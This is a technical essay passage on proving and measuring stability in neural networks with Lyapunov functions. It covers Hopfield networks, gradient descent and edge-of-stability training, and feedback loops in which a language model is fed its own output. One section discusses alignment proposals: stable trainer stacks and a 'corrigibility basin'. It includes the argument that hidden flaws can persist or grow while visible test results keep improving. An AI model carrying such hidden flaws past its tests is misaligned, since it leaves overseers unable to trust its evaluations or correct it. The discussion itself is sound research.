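Solvers and sampling methods scale poorly beyond a few variables because they check the decrease condition piece by piece. When the structure of the equations supplies a Lyapunov function, a few lines of algebra can prove the decrease for any number of variables. Two kinds of neural network dynamics have this structure. In a Hopfield network the weights are fixed and the state is the activity of the units, while in training the state is the list of weights. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind dynamics *on* the network and the second dynamics *of* the network.

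### The energy of a Hopfield network

John Hopfield proposed his network in 1982 as a model of memory. It has N units, and each unit i has a value s_i of +1 or −1. The weight w_ij measures how strongly unit j influences unit i, and no unit influences itself. At each step one unit computes its input

h_i = sum over j of w_ij s_j

and takes the sign of h_i as its new value. If h_i is zero, it keeps its old value. The proposed Lyapunov function is the energy

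E = −½ × (sum over all i and j of w_ij s_i s_j).

Suppose the weights are symmetric, so that w_ij = w_ji, and that unit k flips from s_k to −s_k. Only the terms containing s_k change. Each pair of units appears twice in the sum, with equal weights, so these terms add up to −s_k h_k before the flip and +s_k h_k after it. The energy therefore changes by 2 s_k h_k. The unit flips only if s_k and h_k have opposite signs, so this change equals −2|h_k|, which is negative.

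The network has finitely many states and E falls at every flip, so the flips must stop. If every unit keeps getting turns, the network ends at an equilibrium. A network of 1,000 units has about 10^301 states, but we can prove this without checking each one. If all its weights are +1 or −1, E lies between −499,500 and 499,500, and each flip lowers it by at least 2, so the network comes to rest after at most 499,500 flips.

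A network stores a pattern p of values +1 and −1 when w_ij = p_i p_j for different i and j. If m is the sum of all p_i s_i, the energy is (N − m^2)/2, which is lowest at p and at its mirror image −p. If 400 of 1,000 units start with the wrong value, m is 200. Each wrong unit flips on its first turn, the others stay as they are, and the network recovers p after 400 flips. Vanualailai and Nakagiri (2004) explain in *Exponential and non-exponential convergence of solutions in some classes of nonlinear systems* that such networks recognise things this way, with the presented pattern as the initial state and the equilibrium where the network settles as the answer.

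### Asymmetric weights and simultaneous updates

Without symmetry, the two groups of terms containing s_k no longer match, and the proof fails. Take two units with w_12 = +1 and w_21 = −1. Unit 1 copies unit 2, and unit 2 takes the opposite value to unit 1. If they take turns, starting with unit 2, the state runs through

(1, 1) → (1, −1) → (−1, −1) → (−1, 1) → (1, 1)

and repeats for ever. E is zero in all four states because the two weights cancel. No other choice of energy would help, since a function that never increases must be constant on a cycle.

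Whether the network settles also depends on whether its units update one at a time or all at once. Suppose two units are joined by weights of +1 in both directions and start at (1, −1). If they update one at a time, they settle on the same value after one flip. If both update at once, each takes the other's old value, and the pair alternates between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) forever.

In 1984 Hopfield published a version with graded values in continuous time. Michel, Farrell and Porod, in *Stability Results for Neural Networks*, write it with separate electrical constants for each unit. With those set to 1 and no external input, it is

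u_i' = −u_i + sum over j of w_ij v_j, where v_i = g(u_i)

and g is a bounded function with positive slope, such as tanh. The energy gains one term per unit, the integral of the inverse function of g from 0 to v_i. For symmetric weights, the derivative of E with respect to v_i is then u_i minus the sum of the w_ij v_j, which is −u_i'. Since v_i' = g'(u_i) u_i', where g' is the slope of g, the chain rule gives

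E' = −(sum over i of g'(u_i) (u_i')^2).

This is negative except at an equilibrium, so by LaSalle's principle every trajectory approaches the set of equilibria. Vanualailai and Nakagiri note that Hopfield's function is a special case of one that Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg published in 1983 for a more general class of networks. A language model discussed below uses a modern relative of Hopfield's update inside its loop.

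The energy argument requires symmetry, but convergence does not. Michel and colleagues use a weighted sum of squares of the u_i to prove local stability without assuming symmetric weights. For the pair with weights +1 and −1, now with graded values and g = tanh, take V = (u1^2 + u2^2)/2. Then

V' = −u1^2 − u2^2 + u1 tanh(u2) − u2 tanh(u1).

The last two terms always have opposite signs, and neither is larger in size than |u1 u2|, so together they add at most (u1^2 + u2^2)/2. Hence V' ≤ −V, and every trajectory of the graded network converges to the origin, whereas the two-valued network with the same weights cycles forever.

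### Training as a system that moves downhill

In training, the state θ is the list of all the network's weights, which may have billions of entries. The loss L(θ) measures the network's average error on the training data. *Gradient flow*, an idealised form of training in continuous time, moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

θ' = −∇L(θ), which gives L' = ∇L · θ' = −|∇L|^2.

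Gradient descent is built from a Lyapunov function, the loss, so nobody has to search for one. The loss falls wherever the gradient is not zero, however many weights the network has.

A falling loss does not mean that the weights reach a particular minimum, or any minimum. Consider a network with two weights and the loss

L = (w1 w2 − 1)^2/2.

The minima of the loss form the curve w1 w2 = 1, and gradient flow keeps w1^2 − w2^2 constant. A trajectory that starts near one minimum therefore usually ends at a different one nearby, so each minimum is stable but not asymptotically stable. The curve as a whole does attract nearby trajectories. A trajectory that starts with w2 = −w1 converges to (0, 0), where the gradient is zero but the loss is still 0.5.

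### The largest safe step

A computer takes steps instead. *Gradient descent* with step size η is the map

θ(new) = θ − η ∇L(θ).

Suppose the gradient changes by at most β per unit distance, which means that the loss has curvature at most β in every direction. Partway through the step, at θ − sη∇L(θ) with s between 0 and 1, the gradient differs from ∇L(θ) by at most βsη|∇L(θ)|. Integrating the rate of change of L from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

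L(new) ≤ L(old) − η|∇L|^2 + (βη^2/2)|∇L|^2 = L(old) − η(1 − βη/2)|∇L|^2.

This inequality, the *descent lemma*, is the decrease condition for a map, with L as the Lyapunov function. If η is below 2/β, L strictly decreases at every step where the gradient is nonzero.

For L = 10 θ^2, the curvature is 20 and the limit on η is 0.1. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − 20η. At η = 0.05 this factor is zero, so a single step reaches the minimum. At η = 0.11 it is −1.2, so the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time and the loss grows by 44 per cent per step, from 10 to about 383 after ten steps. Gradient flow on the same loss converges from every starting point. The discrete steps are a different system from the flow, as they were for the simulated pendulum.

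For most networks, no single β bounds the curvature at all possible weights. In the two-weight example, the curvature grows without limit as the weights do. But β only needs to bound the curvature on the set of weights whose loss is at most the starting loss. With η below 2/β, a step cannot leave this set. To leave, it would first have to reach a boundary point where the loss equals the starting loss, but the inequality holds up to that point, so the loss there is strictly below the starting loss.

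### Training at the edge of stability

In practice, people choose the step size by trial, and the curvature changes during training. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, runs the two-weight example with η = 0.95 from a start near (1.6, 0.4). The loss first jumps from 0.064 to 0.66, so it fails as a Lyapunov function, but it then decays and the training succeeds. Gradient flow from (1.6, 0.4) would end at a minimum with a curvature of about 3.1, which is unstable for these steps because the curvature exceeds 2/η ≈ 2.11. Gradient descent instead bounces across the valley until it settles at a flatter minimum, with curvature 2.01.

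Larger networks move towards this limit on their own during training. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when gradient descent uses all the training data at every step, the *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, rises to about 2/η. It then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling overall, with many small rises. Researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) contrasts it with the descent lemma, which predicts steady convergence for smooth functions.

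Farid measured it in a very small transformer with one block, trained to predict the next symbol in sequences over an alphabet of 12. Of the 168 runs, which used three random seeds at each of 56 step sizes between 0.02 and 4, 144 trained without diverging. Their final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η, with a median of 1.07. None settled at a fixed point. The loss fluctuated around a slow decline, in a pattern that depended on the step size. In the table, a correlation of −1 between successive fluctuations means that the loss alternates exactly between higher and lower.

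| Step size | Correlation between successive fluctuations of the loss (medians for the three seeds) |
| --- | --- |
| below 0.05 | −0.99 to −0.97 |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.95 to −0.92 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.74 to −0.68 |
| 1 and above | −0.66 to −0.32 |

No single step size separated the runs that trained from those that diverged. With one seed, a run with step size 1.68 diverged while one with 2.47 trained, so reducing the step size does not always make a run safer.

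Farid examined 26 runs with a more accurate method of computing eigenvalues, which put the sharpness between 1.05 and 1.14 times 2/η, with a median of 1.11. The cruder method used for the 144 runs gave only 1.02 to 1.07 on these 26, so the median of 1.07 for the 144 runs is probably too low. At every step measured, two to six directions had curvature above 2/η, but the curvature along the step the weights took averaged 2/η to within 0.2 per cent. Replacing β with 2/η makes the decrease term in the descent lemma zero, so the slow decline of the loss must come from smaller effects, such as changes in curvature within a step.

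Why does the sharpness stay near 2/η? Damian and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2022 that uses two variables, the swing q along the sharpest direction and the sharpness λ:

q(new) = (1 − ηλ) q

λ(new) = λ + η(α − c q^2)

with positive constants α and c. When λ is above 2/η, the swing grows. Once q^2 exceeds α/c, the sharpness starts to fall, and when it drops below 2/η the swing shrinks again. Then α pushes the sharpness back up. This accounts for one sharp direction. Farid found several, which change order from step to step, and leaves open why the oscillation stays bounded in that case.

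### Period doubling and chaos

A loss with two minima shows what happens beyond the limit. Take L = (u^2 − 1)^2/4, with minima at u = 1 and u = −1, both of curvature 2. Gradient descent is the map

u(new) = u − η(u^3 − u),

and the minima lose stability at η = 1. Just above this, u alternates between two values a and b around a minimum. Setting a(new) = b and b(new) = a gives

ab = 1/η and a^2 + b^2 = 1 + 1/η.

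At η = 1.05 the two values are about 1.091 and 0.873, and the loss alternates forever between 0.009 and 0.014, rising on every second step.

Over two steps, a small displacement from this orbit is multiplied by 9 − 2(1 + η)^2, the product of the map's slopes at a and b. The orbit is stable while this factor lies between −1 and 1, which holds for η between 1 and √5 − 1, or about 1.236. In Farid's simulations, a cycle of four values replaces the cycle of two near this upper limit, and a cycle of eight appears near η = 1.29. From about 1.31, Farid found no cycle of up to 64 values. Near 1.6, the motion is chaotic and u jumps between the two minima.

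Farid does not claim such a cascade for the transformer, because the slow decline of the loss hides any period longer than two. In a direct measurement, small displacements changed by factors between 0.9998 and 1.019 every two steps. At the upper end, a displacement doubles in about 74 steps, and Farid calls the dynamics neutral or weakly chaotic. These are finite-time Lyapunov exponents of one tiny model, so they are weak evidence about how large language models train. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* that small perturbations can also make training collapse abruptly.

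### Minibatch noise and decrease on average

Large-scale training estimates the gradient from a *minibatch*, a small random sample of the data. Write G for the estimate, and suppose that it equals ∇L on average and that the mean squared length of the error G − ∇L is σ^2. An unlucky sample can raise the loss at any step size, so the decrease condition can only hold on average. Replacing the gradient in the step by G and averaging over samples turns the descent lemma into

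average of L(new) ≤ L(old) − η(1 − βη/2)|∇L|^2 + βη^2 σ^2/2.

The gradient shrinks near a minimum, but the last term does not. Close enough to the minimum, the effect of the noise exceeds that of the gradient, and the loss rises on average. For L = 10 θ^2 with η = 0.05 and σ^2 = 1, this happens when θ is within 0.05 of zero.

Katende (2025), in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, uses the squared distance to the minimum as the Lyapunov function instead. This requires a loss whose curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction, which rules out most neural networks. If the size of the noise does not depend on the weights, one step gives

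average of |new distance|^2 ≤ (1 − 2μη + β^2 η^2)|old distance|^2 + η^2 σ^2.

If η is below 2μ/β^2, the first factor is below 1, and the average squared distance falls towards a floor. In the example above, the floor is 0.0025 at η = 0.05 and 0.00013 at η = 0.005. The smaller step size brings the weights closer to the minimum but takes longer, since each step removes a tenth of the distance. Step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/t at step t, remove the floor, and under standard conditions the weights then converge to the minimum with probability 1.

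The condition on η is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. If the curvature ranges from 0.2 to 20, the condition requires a step size below 0.001, but gradient descent without noise converges for any step size below 0.1.

Training can converge even when the expected squared distance from the minimum increases. Suppose there are two training examples with losses 5 θ^2 and 15 θ^2, and each step uses one of them at random. With η = 0.09, a step multiplies θ by either 0.1 or −1.7. The average of the squares of these factors is 1.45, so the expected squared distance from the minimum grows by 45 per cent per step. But in a typical run the two factors occur about equally often, and one step of each multiplies the distance by 0.17. After 100 steps the typical distance is below 10^−38 of the original, while the average squared distance is enormous because of a few rare runs in which −1.7 occurs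 unusually often. The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the factors' absolute values. It is negative here, which correctly predicts convergence. Chemnitz and colleagues use such exponents to decide when training with minibatches is stable at weights that fit every example exactly.

Katende also asks whether a small displacement of the weights dies out as training continues. It does if some function of the displacement lies between two positive multiples of its squared length and falls by at least a fixed multiple of that squared length at every step. Early versions of the preprint, under a title beginning *Analytic and Variational Stability*, claimed that stability is equivalent to the existence of such a function. The newest version claims only that the function is sufficient for stability. This weaker claim is correct, but the equivalence fails in the two-weight example. There,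 a displacement along the curve of minima neither grows nor shrinks, so it stays bounded, but no function of this kind can keep falling along it.

### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

Many optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum. Their state then includes this average as well as the weights, so the loss alone no longer has to fall. In continuous time a simple version is

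θ' = v, v' = −∇L(θ) − a v, with a > 0.

This system behaves like a damped pendulum whose potential energy is the loss. Momentum can carry the weights to a higher loss, but the total energy L + |v|^2/2 never rises because it changes at the rate −a|v|^2. As with gradient descent, the proof for the continuous-time flow does not carry over to large steps.

Adaptive optimisers also scale the step separately for each weight. If the scales are fixed and positive, the descent lemma still applies after rescaling the weights to match, and the step limit depends on the curvature in the rescaled weights. According to Farid, this rescaled sharpness hovers near its limit during training with adaptive methods. The sharpness limit also differs between optimisers that don't rescale. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* notes that it is below 2/η for sharpness-aware minimisation,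 a method that looks for flat minima.

But Adam, a widely used adaptive optimiser, does not keep the scales fixed. It divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. Without memory in these estimates, every weight moves by exactly η at each step, however small its gradient is. For L = 10 θ^2 and η = 0.1, a weight at 0.03 then jumps to −0.07, which raises the loss from 0.009 to 0.049, and jumps back on the next step. For any fixed η, the loss rises in this way when a weight is within η/2 of the minimum, so no step size makes the loss a Lyapunov function for this rule.

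### What a falling loss says about the trained network

When the descent lemma applies, it gives a definite result about the weights. The loss cannot be negative, so the decreases can't add up to more than the starting loss. After T steps, the smallest squared gradient seen so far is therefore at most

L(start)/(η(1 − βη/2) T).

The gradient tends to zero, although the weights may still be near a saddle such as (0, 0) in the two-weight example.

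The trained network is a different system, whose weights are constant and whose state is the data passing through it. The training loss is an average over the training data, so a low loss doesn't bound how the network responds to other inputs. Ehrhardt and colleagues cite adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the output changes a great deal, as an instability of this kind. One can use the weights to bound such changes. Katende proves a bound for standard layered networks which implies that if each layer at most doubles the distance between two inputs, ten layers multiply it by at most 1,024.

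It also does not show that a network is stable when its output becomes its next input. Suppose the true system is x(t+1) = 0.99 x(t), and we fit the model x(t+1) = w x(t) to a single observed step from 1 to 0.99. The loss is (w − 0.99)^2/2. Starting at w = 1.5 with η = 0.1, gradient descent lowers the loss at every step. After 37 steps the loss has fallen by 99.96 per cent, but w is still 1.0003, so the model's output grows without limit when it is fed back as input. After one more step, w is 0.9993 and the model is stable.

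## Which equations a large neural network has, and which are missing

The fitted model in the last example is a single number w, so it is easy to see whether its output grows when it is fed back as input. People run language models in similar loops, and a common view is that Lyapunov's method cannot handle them because the equations are missing. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, says that the rule of such a loop is a neural network with "no closed-form expression", and that nobody can verify conditions such as a Lipschitz bound for it. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Characterizing System Stability* (2025) says more generally that methods based on Lyapunov functions often rely on explicit governing equations.

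A language model's equations exist, and its developer's computers evaluate them whenever the model writes a word. But the equations needed for a Lyapunov test may still be unavailable in four different senses. The developer may keep the weights secret. The equations may be too large to analyse. The model may be in a feedback loop with people and websites, for which there are no equations. Or nobody may have specified which states the system should return to, a problem that neither access to the weights nor more computing power can solve.

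### The maps of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Farid describes this with two maps, in addition to the training map of the previous section.

One map goes from layer to layer. The model represents each token by a list of d numbers, so a text of n tokens becomes a table x with n rows and d columns. Layer k changes the table by the rule

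x(k+1) = x(k) + f_k(x(k)).

The function f_k has two parts. The first, *attention*, multiplies each token's list by a fixed matrix, then adds to each token's original list a weighted average of the results for that token and all earlier ones. Apart from some rescaling, the weight of token j in token i's average is proportional to exp((A x_i) · (B x_j)), where A and B are matrices of trained weights. The second part is a small network that changes each token's list separately. After the last layer, another matrix turns the last token's list into a score z_y, called a logit, for each possible next token y.

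The other map goes from token to token. Its state s is the whole text so far. The model draws the next token y with probability proportional to exp(z_y(s)/T), where T > 0 is the temperature. The new state is s followed by y. Each step runs through all the layers.

Every operation here is a multiplication, an exponential, a division or some other standard function, so the rule has a closed-form expression, though printing it would mean printing billions of weights. But the result of running the loop for a long time has no closed form. The pendulum has the same problem, and Lyapunov devised his second method for such cases.

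### Where the standard definitions stop applying

*LILAD* (2025), a paper about learning stable models from data, states the usual discrete-time theorem. The theorem assumes a single rule, a state with a fixed number of entries, and steps that go on forever. Farid lists three weak points in treating language models as dynamical systems, and each conflicts with one of these assumptions.

The layer map stops after 6 to about 100 steps, so asymptotic stability and the region of attraction, which are defined by what happens as t → ∞, don't apply. Stability alone is too easy to satisfy, because with a fixed number of continuous layers, the change in the output can be kept as small as one likes by making the change in the input small enough.

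A more useful question is how much a change can grow. If no layer stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of 1.1, then 100 layers stretch it by at most 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Ehrhardt and colleagues cite the objection that such products overestimate growth too much to be useful. For example, suppose one layer multiplies x1 by 10 and x2 by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. The product of the two bounds is 100, but the two layers together leave x1 and x2 unchanged. Farid's measurements on Pythia, a family of open language models, suggest that training widens the gap between the bound and the actual growth. It makes each layer stretch small changes more, while the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned.

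Even a pessimistic bound gives a guarantee. If the whole network stretches distances by at most a factor of L and the leading token's logit is ahead by m, no input change smaller than m/(2L) can alter which token leads. For m = 1 and L = 13,800, the leading token stays the same for input changes of up to 0.000036. Ehrhardt and colleagues derive this guarantee for classifiers, and it applies to language models because choosing the most likely next token is classification with very many classes. They also describe networks in which no layer increases distances, so L is 1 at any depth. For example, a layer can take a small enough gradient step on a convex function. Ordinary language models don't have this design.

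A changing rule causes different trouble. Farid makes this point about training, where the data and the step size vary, but he also notes that each layer has its own weights. An equilibrium must then satisfy every rule, and the eigenvalues of the individual rules no longer determine stability. Take the matrices

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

Applying either matrix repeatedly brings every state to zero, because all the eigenvalues are 0.5, but alternating between them multiplies some states by 4.49 every two steps. LaSalle's principle in its usual form also needs a fixed rule. When the rule changes, one can still use a V that decreases under every rule, or a V that changes from step to step. This is feasible for the layers of a trained network, because they are all known in advance. For training, V would have to decrease for every batch of data that might come next.

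When the network generates text, its state is the text so far, which grows at every step. A text never equals a longer one, so F(s) = s has no solution and there are no cycles. The definitions of stability, asymptotic stability and the region of attraction all use the distance |x(t) − p|, which is undefined for lists of different lengths.

Keeping only the last 4,096 tokens would restore a fixed state space. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, there are about 10^21,224 such texts, so a model that always picks the most likely token must eventually repeat itself, though perhaps not within a practical time. But for a model that reads the whole text, the last few tokens are not a state, because two texts with the same ending can continue differently. Farid found that the longer GPT-2 and Pythia have been in a repetition loop, the harder it is to break, up to a limit.

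The decrease condition does not require a distance, since V can be any number computed from a text, such as the average number of more tokens the model will generate before it ends the text. If this number is finite, it falls by exactly one per step on average. Like Massera's integral, however, it is no shortcut, because computing it requires running the model.

### When the developer withholds the weights

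If the developer keeps the weights secret, the equations exist, but outsiders can only submit text and read the replies. They have to test the network from data, as they would a system with unknown equations, and they cannot control its internal state. If the service adds hidden instructions, they also do not know the full text the network receives.

Tacheny's experiments need only this kind of access. A program repeatedly gives the model its own last output with the same instruction, for example to paraphrase it. A separate *embedding model* turns each output into a vector of length 1, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors settled into a cluster when the instruction was to paraphrase, but kept moving when it was to negate.

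Tacheny calls the first behaviour "contractive", meaning only that one trajectory stays in one cluster. Contraction in the sense used for the Lorenz system is different because it concerns every pair of trajectories. The vectors are also not states, since two texts may have the same vector and continue differently. Tacheny also defines an "exploratory" regime, which may include unbounded movement, but movement among vectors of length 1 is always bounded because they are never more than 2 apart. Tacheny acknowledges that the results are observations over finitely many steps and do not establish convergence.

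Secrecy of this kind is a question of access. An auditor who receives the weights can calculate everything that the developer can.

### When the equations are too large

The size of the state matters more than the number of weights. A text of 4,096 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has a state of 16.8 million numbers. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies a much smaller state in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with about half a billion weights. The state is a single list of 896 numbers that follows a fixed prompt. Each step replaces this list with an average of the token vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token.

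| | Jones's map | Text of 4,096 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers in the state | 896 | 16.8 million |
| Entries in the Jacobian | 802,816 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| Coefficients of a quadratic V | 401,856 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Storage for these coefficients | 3.2 megabytes | 1,100 terabytes |

A quadratic form in n variables has n(n + 1)/2 coefficients, and the last row allows 8 bytes for each. If an exponentially stable equilibrium of the smaller map is known, a laptop can solve the Lyapunov equation there in seconds. For the larger state, the solution would fill dozens of large hard disks. The standard method would also need about 6.6 trillion times as many operations as for the smaller map, because its operation count grows with the cube of n. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Characterizing System Stability* fits a quadratic V to recorded trajectories without using the governing equations,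 but a general quadratic form still has the same number of coefficients.

A large network's size makes it impractical to search all quadratic functions for a Lyapunov function V, but the network could still have a V with a short formula, such as Hopfield's energy. Hopfield's energy requires symmetric weights, which trained transformers don't generally have, so the transformer architecture doesn't automatically provide a V.

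Even for the smaller state, which has 896 variables, proving a decrease over a large region is infeasible if the proof has to divide the region along every variable. Halving each variable's range once produces about 5 × 10^269 boxes. A proof about a tiny neighbourhood may need only one box, and Jones has obtained such proofs for some repeating orbits.

### Exact derivatives, and what they leave open

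The linearised equations are available for any open model made of smooth operations. *Automatic differentiation* computes them by applying the chain rule to each elementary operation as the program runs, and the result is exact apart from rounding. In forward mode, one run gives the derivative of the map in one direction, so 896 runs give the whole Jacobian of Jones's map.

Jones checked such derivatives at one state, in eight random directions. Forward mode agreed with a separate exact formula to about one part in 10^13. The usual estimate from two nearby states,

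(F(x + hu) − F(x − hu))/(2h),

was at least 10,000 times less accurate, even with the best choice of h. Large steps miss the curvature of F, and below about 3 × 10^−6 the rounding errors take over.

A research group at the Technical University of Munich also uses the differentiability of neural networks to study stability, but it trains the networks on data from another system. The derivative it computes is therefore that of the fitted model rather than the original system. As the example x' = −x + h sin(πx/h) showed, a model with tiny errors in its values can still have the wrong slope. This problem doesn't arise when studying a language model, because the network is itself the system being studied.

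Even an exact derivative describes the dynamics only near the point where it is taken. The eigenvalue test applies only at an equilibrium or along a repeating orbit, which one has to find first.

Choosing a discrete token removes the smoothness. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, the map from its internal numbers to the chosen token is constant except at ties, where it jumps. The map's Jacobian is zero wherever it exists, so every equilibrium away from a tie passes the eigenvalue test for exponential stability.

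This verdict is correct but may apply only to starting points very close to the equilibrium. For example, the map with F(x) = 0 for x below 0.001 and F(x) = 1 for all other x has slope zero at its equilibrium at zero, but a trajectory that starts at 0.001 goes to 1 and stays there.

If the state is the text itself, every equilibrium counts as asymptotically stable, so the definition can't separate stable equilibria from unstable ones. Suppose the distance between two texts of the same length is the number of tokens that differ. Different texts are then at least 1 apart, so with δ = 1/2, the only starting state within δ of an equilibrium is the equilibrium itself. A Lyapunov function can still prove that the system comes to rest, as Hopfield's energy does for units with two values.

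The equations are still available when the model samples tokens at random. The average of V after the next token is a finite sum over the vocabulary, with 151,936 terms for Jones's model, so one can check exactly whether V decreases on average from a given text. The same check two tokens ahead requires a sum of 23 billion terms.

Jones's map is smooth because it feeds back an average instead of a chosen token. As T tends to zero, it approaches the map that always picks the most likely token, except near ties. Neither map describes ordinary text generation, because in both the prompt stays fixed and the text does not grow. Smoothness can also fail if the network is a *mixture of experts*, in which a selector decides which parts of the network process each token. Jones notes that the map may jump where the selection changes.

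### People, tools and the web

A language model in use exchanges information with tools and users. A calculator or a compiler is a program, so its rule can become part of F, but no one has an equation for a user's next message or for what a web search will return next month.

A bound can sometimes replace a missing equation. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats the language model as the unknown part. The model supplies settings for a controller, and the error in those settings counts as a disturbance d. If the loop with ideal settings is input-to-state stable, a bounded error leads only to a bounded deviation in the long run. Software can enforce a bound on the error by restricting the settings to a fixed range, whatever the model writes.

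For example, if x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + d(t) and |d| never exceeds 0.1, the state x ends up within 0.2 of zero, whatever causes the disturbance d.

This is harder to do for people and the web, because they react to what the model writes. For instance, an agent may publish a page that a later search returns to it. In the example, suppose the reaction d can be as large as a fixed share of |x|. If that share is 0.4, the state still shrinks by at least a tenth per step, but at 0.6 it can grow by a tenth per step. The proof therefore requires a bound on how strongly the outside world responds. A machine's data sheet may supply one, but there is no obvious way to measure the size of a reply in a conversation, let alone limit it.

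### A target that nobody has specified

A proof of stability also needs an equilibrium or a target set, which is easy to state for a pendulum. For a neural network, "the model behaves well" defines a set of states only with a test for which states belong to it, and the published weights do not provide that test.

Bricman (2022), in *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers*, discusses stable regions as a possible aid to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The essay, published on the Alignment Forum, describes a stack of optimisers. A training algorithm, the "trainer", changes the model, a second system, "trainer2", changes the trainer, and human researchers change trainer2. In one version, people supply some examples of good behaviour, and trainer2 uses them to develop an evaluator for training.

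If trainer2 is stable in Bricman's sense, the exact choice of examples matters little, because all plausible starting points lead to the same kind of trainer. He suggests testing this by running trainer2 many times from slightly different examples and measuring how far apart the results are.

His basic definition is weaker than Lyapunov's. He calls a region stable if a slight push does not make an object leave it permanently. Vinograd's system meets this definition because every trajectory eventually returns, but its origin is unstable in Lyapunov's sense. To turn the proposal into a claim that a Lyapunov function could prove, one would need the following.

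| | What the proof needs | What Bricman offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Everything that fixes the next trainer, including data, settings and evaluator | The trainer, without a list of its variables |
| Rule | Trainer2 as a map, with a bound on later human intervention | Several possible designs in outline |
| Target | A test for whether a trainer produces aligned models | None |
| V | A number that is lowest on the target and falls at each step | The spread of sampled runs |

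The spread of the runs is related to contraction, which concerns only the distance between two trajectories. Checking for contraction therefore doesn't require knowing where they end up, but it also can't show that they end up in a good place. For example, if x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 5 and the desired state is zero, runs that start at −1 and 1 are about 0.002 apart after ten steps, but both are near 10.

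Bricman acknowledges that consistent results need not be good. He still thinks stability slightly raises the chance of alignment, because human values seem fairly stable across time and place. He also expects distorted versions of those values to be too incompatible to form one large basin. No measurements support this intuition. In the example, changing the 5 to any other number moves the equilibrium but does not change the size of its region of attraction. Bricman also worries that a very stable process could lock in values that people would later want to change.

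Even measuring the spread requires a distance between trainers, which he finds hard to define. One can compare two models' output probabilities on the same text, but the models may disagree on text that nobody tried. He suggests searching for the input on which they disagree most, then adapting methods that prove bounds for all inputs. This resembles searching for counterexamples to a candidate V, followed by a proof. If this worked, it would supply a distance, but the target would still be missing.

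A more widely discussed proposal concerns *corrigible* AI systems, which accept and assist correction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Paul Christiano's argument for it. He argues that an AI that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer wants the approximation to improve, so a neighbourhood of starting preferences should lead to the same basin. Here the state would be the AI's preferences, the rule would be one round of redesign, and V would be the distance between those preferences and what the overseer wants.

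The essay's objection is that testing reveals only some flaws. Engineers correct those, and the remaining flaws appear later, when the AI works under conditions the tests did not cover. Suppose a measures the visible flaws and b the hidden ones, and each round of redesign halves a and leaves b unchanged. Then a^2 falls in every round, but it is not a Lyapunov function for the state (a, b) = (0, 0), because it is also zero at (0, 5). The function a^2 + b^2 never rises, but LaSalle's principle guarantees only that a tends to zero. If b instead grows by even 1 per cent per round, (0, 0) is unstable, although every test result keeps improving.

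Christiano's argument could still hold if the AI reports b itself. The essay argues in reply that the AI, like its engineers, would have to guess how it will behave under future conditions. The essay's conclusion that this route is nearly certain to fail relies on the author's rough estimate of how many hidden flaws are possible, because nobody has the actual rule.

Even if every flaw were visible, the overseer's preferences might be the wrong target. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* points out that overseers may have distorted values, so safety would also require a basin around the correct values. It asks whether such a basin exists and how anyone could find out. A commenter guesses that the basin is wide in some directions and very narrow in others, like the ellipses from the Lyapunov equation that were 70 times longer than wide. Testing that guess would require a definition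 of correct values precise enough to tell whether a given AI and its overseer are moving towards them.

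## What has been proved and measured when a language model is fed its own output

Jones's loop, which feeds back an average of token vectors, avoids most of the difficulties described in the previous section. The weights are public, no people or websites take part, and the state always has the same length. Nobody has to specify good behaviour, because the only question is whether the state settles down. We can therefore use the loop to see which properties of a real language model can be proved and which can only be measured.

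### The loop and its derivative

In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the model that Jones examined most closely, the state x is the vector of 896 numbers that follows the fixed prompt, here 37 tokens long. Write e_t for the vector that represents token t, called its *embedding*, and E for the matrix with the embeddings as rows. The *softmax* function turns the model's next-token scores z(x) into probabilities p_t at temperature T, and the next state is the average embedding:

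F(x) = E^T softmax(z(x)/T) = sum over all tokens t of p_t e_t.

Some recent inference methods also feed averages back into the model. One of them, Soft Thinking, replaces each chosen token with an average over the most probable tokens, but the context grows as the method runs.

Besides the temperature, the experiments vary a *steering strength* α. After one of the middle layers, the program adds α times a fixed vector to the model's internal state at every position, without changing any weights. The main steering vector is the average difference between the model's internal states for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. At α = 0.07, the added vector is 7 per cent as long as a typical internal state.

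Every new state is an average of embeddings, so after one step the state lies in the set K of all such averages. K is closed, bounded and convex, and no trajectory leaves it, so the motion is bounded without any need for a Lyapunov function. Brouwer's theorem also guarantees that a continuous map from such a set into itself has an equilibrium there. Whether the equilibrium is stable depends on the derivative, which is a product of three factors:

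DF(x) = (1/T) × Σ × J.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings under the probabilities p_t, and J is the Jacobian of the transformer's final internal vector h(x) with respect to its input x. This form requires *tied* embeddings, meaning that the model also uses the embedding matrix E to compute its scores, z = E h(x).

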